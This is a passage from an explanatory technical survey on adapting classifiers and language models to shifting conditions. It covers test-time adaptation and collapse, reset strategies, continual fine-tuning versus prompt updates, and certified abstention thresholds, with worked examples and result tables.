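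The weighted penalties also need more memory, because they require storing an importance value for each parameter along with the old weights. The full Fisher information matrix, which has a value for each pair of parameters, is far too large to store for most networks. Schliserman and colleagues cite several studies in which the plain penalty did about as well as the weighted ones.

No penalty of this kind provides information about which parameters would work in both environments. In the four-parameter example, u₁ was zero in every earlier stage, so a pull toward the old parameters does nothing to raise it. Including a single saved example from A in the data during the stage in B does raise it, because training then has to fit both environments at once, and the nearest parameters that do so have u₁ at about 3.

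## A vision model that adapts itself without labels as conditions recur

The updated models in the last two sections learned from labelled data, but nobody labels the images a camera takes in everyday use. Test-time adaptation continues training without labels. The deployed classifier takes gradient steps on the images it receives, using a loss that depends only on its own predictions. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) gives the example of a surveillance camera whose lighting conditions recur every day. Its classifier has to adapt to night images without getting worse at classifying the next morning's images.

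TENT, a widely used method that Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, minimizes the entropy of the classifier's predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. Minimizing it makes the classifier more confident in the answers it already gives.

### What an entropy step does to the boundary

With two classes, let z be the score and p = s(z) the probability of the positive class. The entropy is

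H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

A step against this gradient raises a positive score and lowers a negative one. For a linear classifier, the update is:

w becomes w + η z p(1 − p) x.

The entropy update has the same form as the update with labels, except that the sign of the score replaces the true label. If a positive example has a score of −3, a labelled step raises the score with a factor of 0.95, but an entropy step lowers it further with a factor of 0.14.

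The size of the factor, |z| p(1 − p), is zero on the boundary, peaks at about 0.22 for scores near 1.5 on either side, and drops to 0.015 at a score of 6. Inputs fairly close to the boundary therefore have the most influence, and the boundary moves away from them whether or not the classifier got them right. Inputs on opposite sides partly cancel each other's effect, so the boundary tends to settle in a gap between groups of inputs, which helps if the gap separates the classes.

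Suppose equal numbers of negative and positive inputs lie at −2 and +2, and the score is x + b with b = 0. A change in the light then adds 1 to every input, moving the groups to −1 and 3. If only b is trained, the negative group pushes it down with a factor of 0.197 and the positive group pushes it up with a factor of 0.136. The downward push is larger, so b falls and the boundary moves from 0 to 1, midway between the groups, which corrects for the new light without using labels.

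If the change adds 2.5 instead, the groups lie at 0.5 and 4.5. Both now have positive scores and push b up, so the boundary moves left, away from both groups. The classifier labels everything positive with growing confidence, and the entropy approaches its minimum of zero. Nothing in the loss distinguishes this result from a successful adaptation. The failure begins with a change of about 1.6, where the distant positive group starts to push b up more strongly than the negative group next to the boundary pushes it down. The original boundary still separates the groups correctly at that point, so the classifier would have been right without adaptation.

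### New statistics and gradient steps

TENT takes gradient steps on only a small part of the network, the learned scales and shifts in its batch normalization layers. These layers, which many image networks contain, subtract an average from each internal signal, divide by a standard deviation, then multiply by the scale and add the shift. A frozen network uses averages and standard deviations stored during training, but TENT recalculates them from each incoming batch.

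In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) measured how much each part contributes. They used CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. On average across these 75 conditions, new statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.17 percentage points and TENT raised it by 13.29, so the entropy steps added only about one point. At the highest severity, accuracy was 56.5 per cent for the frozen network, 79.6 per cent with new statistics and 81.4 per cent with TENT.

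TENT did worse than the frozen network in six conditions, all mild corruptions on which the frozen network was already at least 90 per cent accurate. The largest reported loss was 1.14 points, on slightly brightened images.

Statistics computed from each new batch work best if every batch contains a typical mix of classes. In the example with two groups, subtracting the batch average would immediately remove either change in the light. But if a batch contained only positive inputs with some spread, subtracting their average would centre them on the boundary, and the classifier would label about half of them negative. A camera can produce such batches because consecutive frames tend to show the same things.

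### Twenty visits to the same conditions

Earlier tests usually exposed a model to each condition once. Hoang and colleagues repeated the sequence of corruptions 20 times at the highest severity, carrying over the adapted parameters. They also grouped the images so that a few classes dominated each batch, although all classes were equally common overall.

They define a model as collapsed when it has stopped predicting some classes that still occur in the data. They consider this irreversible unless someone restores the original parameters.

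The table shows error rates for some of the methods the team compared. The team did not include TENT in its comparison. EATA minimizes entropy but skips unreliable or redundant images and penalizes changes to important parameters. RoTTA keeps a small, class-balanced memory of recent images. RDumb regularly restores all the original parameters. PeTTA is the team's own method. ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions to ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 classes.

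| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| EATA | 81.6% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 54.1% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
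| PeTTA | 24.3% | 22.8% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

RoTTA looked clearly better than the frozen network after one visit, but it was worse on both datasets from the seventh visit on. By the end of the CIFAR-10-C test, it labelled almost every animal as a deer and vehicles in general as airplanes. TRIBE had the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C throughout the 20 visits, but it showed signs of collapse when the test was extended to 40. On ImageNet-C, its error rose from 79.8 to 96.5 per cent between the tenth and twelfth visits.

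### How a small error grows

Hoang and colleagues explain the decline with a much simpler classifier. Each input is a single number from one of two normal distributions. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and gives each new input the label under which it is more likely. It then treats these labels, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true. After a batch, the estimated mean of class 0 becomes

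(1 − α) × old estimate + α × average of the inputs just labelled 0,

where α is the update rate. This imitates a common design in which one copy of a network trains on pseudo-labels, and a second copy, which supplies them, follows the first as a slow moving average. It is not entropy minimization, but it has the same weakness, because both methods reinforce the current answer.

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the true means, and let ε be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. If ε stayed constant, the estimate would settle a fraction ε of the way from μ₀ to μ₁. But as it moves toward μ₁, the boundary moves too, so the classifier labels more of class 1 as 0 and ε grows. The team's analysis gives a condition for the estimate to keep moving:

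ε > 1 − d/|μ₀ − μ₁|,

where d is the current distance from the estimate to μ₁. At the start d equals |μ₀ − μ₁|, so any error at all satisfies the condition. Once the estimate has moved a quarter of the way, ε has to exceed 25 per cent. If ε stays ahead of this rising limit until it equals the share of class 1 in the data, every input receives the label 0.

In a simulation, the two classes were equally common, with means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1. The team flipped 10 per cent of the correct positive pseudo-labels in every batch. The classifier gradually assigned all the data to class 0, which ended with a mean of about 1 and a variance of about 2, as the theory predicts. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate. The simulation shows that persistent errors in one direction can cause collapse, but not how often real changes in conditions would produce such errors, because the researchers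 introduced them deliberately.

In the analysis, collapse depends on how common each class is, how far apart the classes are, the update rate, and the pseudo-labels' error rate. The distance between classes also mattered in the real network, where classes that the original network represented similarly were more likely to merge when RoTTA collapsed.

### Slowing down as the network drifts

PeTTA, short for persistent test-time adaptation, adjusts training according to how far the network has changed. For each class, it compares the average of the network's internal features with the original average. It turns the difference into a number γ, which is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 as the difference grows. After averaging γ over the classes predicted in the batch, it sets

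pull toward the original parameters = γλ₀, update rate = (1 − γ)α₀,

where λ₀ and α₀ are fixed in advance. At γ = 0.9, the update rate is a tenth of its normal value. PeTTA also penalizes predictions that differ from the original network's predictions for the same image.

The team tested these parts separately. The table gives average error over the 20 visits:

| Protection | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
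|---|---|---|
| None of these | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Constant pull toward the original parameters | 42.0% | 92.9% |
| Penalty on changed predictions only | 25.4% | 68.1% |
| All of PeTTA | 22.8% | 60.5% |

A constant penalty for moving away from the old parameters, the usual way to limit forgetting when training with labelled data, had almost no effect here. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that even their adjustable penalty can't guarantee that errors never build up. PeTTA also needs feature statistics from the original kind of data, which the company running the camera may not have.

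### Whether to return to the original parameters

A full reset erases all accumulated errors, but also everything the network has learned about conditions that will return. If a camera's classifier adapts to the night and is reset at dawn, it has to start again the next evening. RDumb's results are consistent with this, since its error neither rose nor fell much over 20 visits.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how resets affected accuracy on CCC-Hard, a long stream of ImageNet photographs in which severe corruptions blend into one another. They used RDumb to restore the original parameters every 1,000 batches in a network adapted with ETA, a version of EATA without its safeguard against forgetting. About 40 per cent of the resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by an average of 11.55 percentage points.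 The others raised it by an average of 4.32 points. After a drop, the network needed an average of 214 batches to recover. Even so, average accuracy over the stream was 9.77 per cent with resets and 0.32 per cent without.

ASR (adaptive and selective reset) measures how concentrated each batch's predictions are on a few classes, and resets layers only when that concentration exceeds its running average. It restores the layers nearest the output first, because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels starts there, and restores more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. A penalty then pulls important parameters toward their averages from before earlier resets, which recovers some of the lost knowledge.

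The team added both kinds of reset to ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted parameters with the original ones. The ImageNet-C test repeated the four corruptions on which the frozen network was least accurate. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | CCC-Hard | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | ImageNet-C, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.3% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| PeTTA | 6.0% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| ROID | 12.5% | 35.3% | 38.0% |
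| ROID with full resets | 15.4% | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| ROID with ASR | 22.2% | 35.7% | 43.0% |

Full resets helped ROID on the long, difficult stream but erased nearly all its improvement on recurring conditions. ASR did better on both. The 44 per cent improvement that Lim and colleagues report on CCC-Hard is relative and amounts to 6.8 percentage points. PeTTA remained stable but adapted much less than ROID.

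Both the timing and the extent of ASR's resets contributed to its accuracy. On part of CCC-Hard, it scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent when the resets came at fixed intervals and 16.0 per cent when each reset restored the whole network.

A batch can also produce concentrated predictions because it contains few classes, and without labels ASR can't distinguish this from the start of a collapse. The running average helps if the stream is always lopsided, but a sudden run of similar images can still trigger an unnecessary reset. Lim and colleagues argue that such resets do little harm because lopsided batches are poor training data. In one of their tests, a lower threshold caused more unnecessary resets but improved accuracy.

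Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *SloMo-Fast*, object that resets erase knowledge that a model should reuse when a condition returns. They proposed a benchmark that cycles through groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather, digital effects and distortion), with varying intervals before a group returns. Their method trains a network with two teachers, one that adapts quickly and one that changes slowly to preserve what it learned in earlier conditions. A later revision of the paper compares it with ASR and PeTTA:

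| Average error on the cyclic benchmark | ASR | PeTTA | SloMo-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.4% | 18.2% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40.5% | 38.6% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 56.4% | 55.2% | 51.9% |

The exact margins are uncertain because the paper's main results give the two versions of SloMo-Fast errors of 14.6 and 15.2 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, not 12.4. TENT's error in those results is 17.0 per cent, lower than ASR's or PeTTA's, although TENT has no protection against collapse. The CIFAR-10-C cycles therefore seem to have been too mild to make TENT collapse. If so, they tested the drawbacks of protective methods more than their benefits.

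Another method, ReservoirTTA, keeps separate parameters for different conditions, as a server operator might keep one model per load. Its error on the cyclic CIFAR-10-C test was 14.6 per cent. Iftee and colleagues object that it needs more storage as the number of conditions grows.

### A stream without collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha tested for collapse directly and found none. They ran 256 batches without resets, starting with six corruptions at the highest severity for 32 batches each. Gaussian noise and motion blur then appeared a second time, each after 160 batches of other corruptions.

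| Corruption | Method | Accuracy, first visit | Accuracy, second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | New statistics only | 72.46% | 72.46% |
| Gaussian noise | TENT | 74.37% | 76.37% |
| Gaussian noise | EATA | 72.46% | 72.46% |
| Motion blur | New statistics only | 85.94% | 85.94% |
| Motion blur | TENT | 86.52% | 86.67% |
| Motion blur | EATA | 86.04% | 86.04% |

TENT had not forgotten either corruption, and it had improved on Gaussian noise. It probably improved partly because Gaussian noise came first in the stream, before TENT had adapted. TENT had already trained on 32 batches when motion blur first appeared, and it gained only 0.15 points on the second visit to motion blur. Using new statistics alone gave identical scores on both visits, which suggests that the same images returned. If so, the second visit was easier than a new night would be for a camera.

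EATA's stability is weaker evidence, because a network that hardly changes has little opportunity to collapse. In the researchers' own reimplementation, EATA's accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points across the 75 conditions.

The shorter stream explains part of the difference from the 20-visit test. The published percentages all fit blocks of 2,048 images, which suggests a stream of 256 batches of 64 images, or about 16,400 images. Each visit in the test by Hoang and colleagues covered 150,000 CIFAR-10-C images, about nine times as many, for a total of 3 million. RoTTA's error rose by less than one point between the first and second visits, so a test of 256 batches would not have shown its collapse either.

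EATA's error was already 81.6 per cent on the first visit, so length can't explain it. Difficulty can't either, since the frozen network's error across all 15 corruptions at the highest severity was 43.5 per cent in both studies. The mix of classes is a more likely cause. Hoang and colleagues let a few classes dominate each batch, while Guha Majumdar and Saha describe no such grouping. Results for other methods support this explanation. CoTTA, which trains on averaged pseudo-labels, had an error of 82.2 per cent on the first visit with grouped classes, but Iftee and colleagues measured 16.5 per cent in a single pass through the same 15 corruptions without describing any grouping. For ROID, the corresponding errors were 72.7 and 16.2 per cent.

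Grouping the classes may matter less on ImageNet-C, where it changed EATA's accuracy only from 47.8 to 47.5 per cent in a test by Lim and colleagues. In their test with four recurring corruptions, EATA's accuracy rose from 31.3 to 36.4 per cent over 20 visits to each, whereas it collapsed in the test with 15 corruptions. The four-corruption test was shorter, with 80 blocks of images instead of 300. But in the longer test, EATA's error had already risen from 60.4 to 79.1 per cent after five visits to each corruption, or 75 blocks, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference unless the blocks differed greatly in size.

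Differences in difficulty between datasets do seem to matter. In Iftee and colleagues' single pass, TENT had an average error of 20.0 per cent on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, its error rose from 37.3 per cent on the first corruption to 93.7 per cent on the fifteenth. Restoring the original parameters before each new corruption reduced the average error from 62.2 to 31.1 per cent on CIFAR-100-C, but only from 20.0 to 18.2 per cent on CIFAR-10-C. With more classes, some are likely to lie closer together, which was a cause of collapse in the analysis of the simple classifier.

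The learning rate is harder to compare because Hoang and colleagues kept each method's settings close to its developers' choices instead of using a common rate. Guha Majumdar and Saha used Adam with a rate of 0.001 and one step per batch. Each step changes a parameter by roughly 0.001 at most, so 256 steps can change it by about 0.25. Twenty visits in batches of 64 would allow about 47,000 steps. Running TENT at several fixed rates through 20 visits, once with mixed batches and once with grouped ones, would show how much each factor contributes.

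## Pretrained language models moved between domains

The classifiers in the earlier cases learned from narrow collections, such as X-rays from two hospitals or readings from one server under one load. A large language model is trained on text from a huge range of sources, so one might object that its training data already covers nearly every environment it will be used in. Users can also add missing information to the prompt, the text the model receives as input, without changing the weights.

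A language model is also a classifier, trained with the same kind of gradient steps. Its classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point in a text it predicts which token comes next. Researchers can therefore test directly whether it forgets and how well it performs in new domains.

### Forgetting that reverses before a document returns

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned language models on the same documents in the same order. Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller dataset. They used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, and news articles from outside its pretraining data. In the main experiment, they drew 100 articles at random and went through them five times, taking ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next. After each article, they measured the loss on all 100.

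In the first pass, the 1-billion-parameter model showed the usual forgetting, with its loss on article 1 rising as it trained on later articles. In the second pass, that loss rose until about the 60th article, then began to fall before the model trained on article 1 again. By the time article 1 returned, the loss had fallen by more than half of its rise during that pass. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. The articles had no systematic overlap and never appeared together in one input. When the researchers shuffled the other 99 articles before each pass, the loss on article 1 kept rising until that article returned, so the recovery depends on the repeated order.

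Recovery also increased with model size, and was much stronger at 410 million parameters than at 160 million and stronger still in larger models, up to 2.8 billion. Models with random starting weights also recovered, but more weakly, so pretraining helps but is not necessary. More gradient steps per article strengthened recovery, while longer articles or frozen layers weakened it. In general, recovery was strongest when the model could fit each article well before moving to the next.

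Yang and colleagues also measured the loss on each article just before training returned to it. Over the second to fifth passes, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss averaged 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling, which correspond to typical probabilities of 36 and 22 per cent for the correct next token. Larger models did not consistently have lower losses, and the largest averaged 1.34 with a fixed order and 1.79 with shuffling. Because the models were tested on their training articles, the results measure memory of those texts rather than skill on new ones.

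### Why a fixed order helps

The team's explanation is that training makes neighbouring documents in the sequence more similar inside the model, so a step on one also lowers the loss on the next. Their toy model shows how this can happen. Each document i is a vector xᵢ, and a slowly trained matrix P maps it to a position Pxᵢ. A second vector, w, changes quickly and jumps to whatever value fits the current document. In the simplest version, the loss is

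½ × (distance between Pxᵢ and w)².

After training on document i, w equals Pxᵢ, the position of document i. The next step moves document i + 1 a little toward w, and then w jumps to that document's position. Each pass therefore draws neighbours together. If the document vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, each step averages a document's position with its predecessor's. Averaging quickly removes differences between close neighbours, but a pattern that varies only once around the cycle fades slowly. This leaves the documents on a ring in their training order, with the last one next to the first.

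The loss on document 1 is then highest when w is on the opposite side of the ring, and it falls as w comes round again. On an evenly spaced ring of 100 documents, the loss would peak at document 51, not far from the measured peak at about the 60th. The real model's weights also support this explanation. When Yang and colleagues reduced the changes in its last-layer weights to three dimensions, the weights followed a spiral with one full turn per pass. A training step on an article also helped the article before it nearly as much as the one after it, which suggests that the model had learned similarity between neighbours and not the direction of the sequence.

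The toy model does not explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in other networks. The effect also requires a fixed order, which day and night follow but server loads and customer requests often don't. Even with a fixed order, the loss on a document stays high in the middle of the cycle, when someone may need the model to remember it.

A later study, *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?* (2026), extended the finding from single documents to pretraining on classes of examples that arrive in predictable bursts. Models also anticipated the next class, and this anticipation was associated with lower training loss. This benefit is absent when tasks never recur. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model kept 19.3 per cent of its recall of a first task after five further updates, but 84.8 per cent when half of each update's training material came from earlier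 tasks.

### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight ways to adapt Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, as its tasks changed.

| Method | What changes between stages |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions in the prompt, which an automatic search rewrites and scores |
| ACE | A list of practical notes in the prompt |
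| SFT | All weights, through training on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights, with a pull toward the previous version's predictions |
| GRPO | All weights, through rewards for answers that score above the average of their group |
| SDPO | All weights, through comparisons of the model's own better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | A compressed memory placed before the prompt; the original weights stay frozen |
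| In-place TTT | A few weights, adjusted to each input without labels and then reset |

No method in the study did well on all four kinds of change. The first was a **domain shift**, from using software tools to answering finance questions and then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each task. GEPA improved accuracy on finance by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after it rewrote the prompt for biology. Instructions in a prompt can therefore be "forgotten" too, because a search that scores them only on the current task can discard those that helped on the previous one. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above the untrained model's accuracy on all three tasks. Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, so some of the losses may reflect a change of format rather than lost knowledge.

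To study factual updates, the researchers tested the model on facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, up to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which looked like serious damage from changing the weights.

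Much of that damage seems to have come from the data. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry, so the researchers built a cleaner test with genuine changes and partial credit for nearly correct answers. On this test, SFT and SDFT neither taught the model the changed facts nor lowered its score on stable ones. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the last group of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, with little or no loss on stable facts. This gain is small and comes from a single run.

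The comparison with the prompt methods may also have been uneven. The paper lists 500 changed facts for training and 50 for validation at each stage but doesn't specify whether they overlap. If they don't, training on the 500 could not teach the model the new values of the other 50, whereas GEPA received scores on validation facts during its search. None of the eight methods looked up the relevant article and added it to the prompt, an obvious remedy for outdated facts.

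To test temporal drift, the researchers trained the model on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether each company's share price would rise in the following 30 days. GEPA, ACE and GRPO did poorly on future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years reached about 62 per cent, but by then only one such year was left, with 50 test reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that changing the weights helped.

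The **agentic sequences** were chains of actions in web applications, where each step depended on the one before. For example, the model had to create an email label, rename it and apply it to a message. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model completed no chain of three steps or more. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by larger models, it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains. ACE's notes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's completion rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. These results can't be compared directly because the models and sources of experience differed, and the ACE experiment had no held-out test chains.

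Larger models without adaptation also failed on long chains. In Gmail, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 70 per cent of single steps, but only 30 per cent of three-step chains, 23 per cent of five-step chains and no ten-step chains. The researchers attribute such declines to difficulty in using a long history of actions. But if each step independently succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the model would complete about 34, 17 and 3 per cent of these chains. These figures are close to the results, so a constant error rate per step would be enough to explain the decline.

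The study mainly tested one fairly small model, and its main weight-changing methods ran for only about 16 gradient steps per stage. Larger models or longer training could change the ranking, so the study does not establish whether changing the prompt or changing the weights is generally better.

### When a model declines to answer

A model can also abstain, which means that it gives no answer and passes the case to a person or another system. It needs a risk score r(x), which estimates how likely the answer to input x is to be wrong, and a threshold τ. It answers only if r(x) ≤ τ. Two numbers describe the result:

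- coverage = the share of inputs that the model answers;
- selective risk = the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong. Its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 40/800, or 5 per cent. In a new regime (a new environment in the stream of inputs), the model may again answer 800 inputs at the same threshold but get 160 wrong. Coverage is still 80 per cent, but selective risk has risen to 20 per cent, so a team that monitored only coverage would miss the increase in errors. Monitoring only selective risk is also insufficient, because a model can avoid all errors by never answering.

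A simple classifier that abstains on low-confidence cases leaves inputs near its decision boundary unanswered, on both sides. This prevents most errors if most of them lie near the boundary, but it does not prevent confident errors on inputs far from the training data.

*SHIFT-JEV*, an October 2026 preprint by Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, studied abstention in language models that choose from a numbered list of options and give each a probability. On four familiar tasks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was 73.3 per cent accurate and one with 4 billion was 91.1 per cent. When the models had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types of request, accuracy fell to 18.4 per cent for the smaller model and 55.4 per cent for the larger. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 47 percentage points for the smaller model and 40 for the larger.

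The larger model lost less accuracy, but still a great deal. Part of the drop came from the long list of options. After fine-tuning on the familiar tasks, the smaller model was 81.2 per cent accurate on bank messages when choosing among five options, but only 18.6 per cent accurate with all 77. Input length can matter too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations from short inputs generalized poorly to long ones.

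### How SHIFT-JEV certifies a threshold

SHIFT-JEV splits labelled examples that the model has not trained on into two halves. On the first half, it fits a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer will be wrong, using signals such as the highest probability, the gap in probability between the two most likely options and the number of options. The regression's output is the risk score. SHIFT-JEV also draws its candidate thresholds from the same half.

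The second half tests these candidate thresholds in order, from the strictest to the most permissive. For each one, the procedure counts the answers and errors and calculates a 90 per cent upper confidence limit on the true selective risk. The threshold passes if this limit is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the model uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the model abstains on everything.

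With 200 answered examples and a target error rate of 10 per cent, a threshold can have at most 14 errors (7 per cent). For a target of 5 per cent, it can have at most 5 (2.5 per cent). Strict targets therefore need many labelled examples or a model that is almost never wrong on the cases it answers.

The guarantee is that, with at least 90 per cent probability over the choice of calibration examples, the selective risk in that regime will not exceed the target. It assumes that the calibration examples and future inputs are exchangeable, meaning that they could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. A random sample of labelled cases from the same regime satisfies this condition. If requests have changed since last year, a threshold certified on last year's requests has no guarantee for this year's. Each new regime needs its own labelled examples. Saeed and colleagues state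 that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

The evaluation counted how often the risk exceeded 10 per cent in 27 tests per model, covering nine shifted environments after each of three separate training runs. All the rules used fine-tuned models. Two of the rules certified the threshold on familiar tasks pooled with two additional tasks that served as practice shifts.

| Rule | Coverage, 0.6B | Risk, 0.6B | Tests above 10% | Coverage, 4B | Risk, 4B | Tests above 10% |
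|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, pooled data | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, pooled data | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

The learned score was clearly better for the smaller model. The full system also estimates each input's regime and chooses a threshold to match, but this added little. The last rule applies the same threshold to every input, using the stricter of the thresholds for familiar tasks and practice shifts. It exceeded the target least often, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

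At a target of 5 per cent, the full system never exceeded the limit, but it answered 0.0 per cent of shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4 per cent with the larger one. A better threshold cannot fix every case, because between 30 and 60 per cent of the smaller model's most confident answers were wrong on the bank messages and on another unfamiliar task, sorting financial tweets by topic. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, both models abstained only about 40 per cent of the time.

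Detectors that monitored the model's confidence or its internal representation of the input caught label shift in at most 1 per cent of cases, because each input still resembled earlier ones. Comparing the counts of predicted labels with their usual frequencies caught 95 per cent of cases with the smaller model and 99 per cent with the larger one, but raised false alarms in 6 and 10 per cent of unchanged streams respectively.

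### When SHIFT-JEV accepts an update

If labelled data arrive from a new regime, SHIFT-JEV trains a small set of added weights on them and on saved examples from earlier regimes. It then compares the old and updated versions on 80 new examples kept out of training, using a sign test that counts only the examples that exactly one version gets right. It adopts the update if two equally good versions would produce a result at least this favourable to the update less than 10 per cent of the time, and if accuracy on earlier regimes falls by no more than 5 percentage points. Otherwise it keeps the old version.

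Suppose that only the updated version is right on 12 examples, and only the old version is right on 5. The probability is 7 per cent, so the update passes. If the counts are 11 and 6, the probability is 17 per cent, and SHIFT-JEV rejects the update even though accuracy rose by more than 6 points on the 80 examples.

Saeed and colleagues tested this on a sequence of bank messages, more familiar data, financial tweets and requests to a digital assistant. The smaller model's final average accuracy was 70.5 per cent, compared with 66.3 to 68.1 per cent under five other training methods. SHIFT-JEV correctly rejected the update on familiar data in all three runs. But most of the gain came from the training method. Removing the saved examples lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while accepting every update lowered it by only 1.2.

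The same rule was too strict for the larger model. It rejected the update for financial tweets in all three runs, although accuracy on the 80 examples had risen by 2.5 to 7.5 points. The final model scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than those produced by the other methods. A strong model has less room to improve, so confirming a gain takes more labelled examples.

The team also certified a separate threshold for each new regime, using 160 labelled examples. In the one run examined, the larger model could then answer 67.0 per cent of the digital assistant requests with a risk of 3.5 per cent. On familiar tasks, the smaller model's risk was 11.6 per cent, above the 10 per cent target. On bank messages, accuracy had risen to 56 per cent for the smaller model and 68 per cent for the larger one, but both still abstained on every message.
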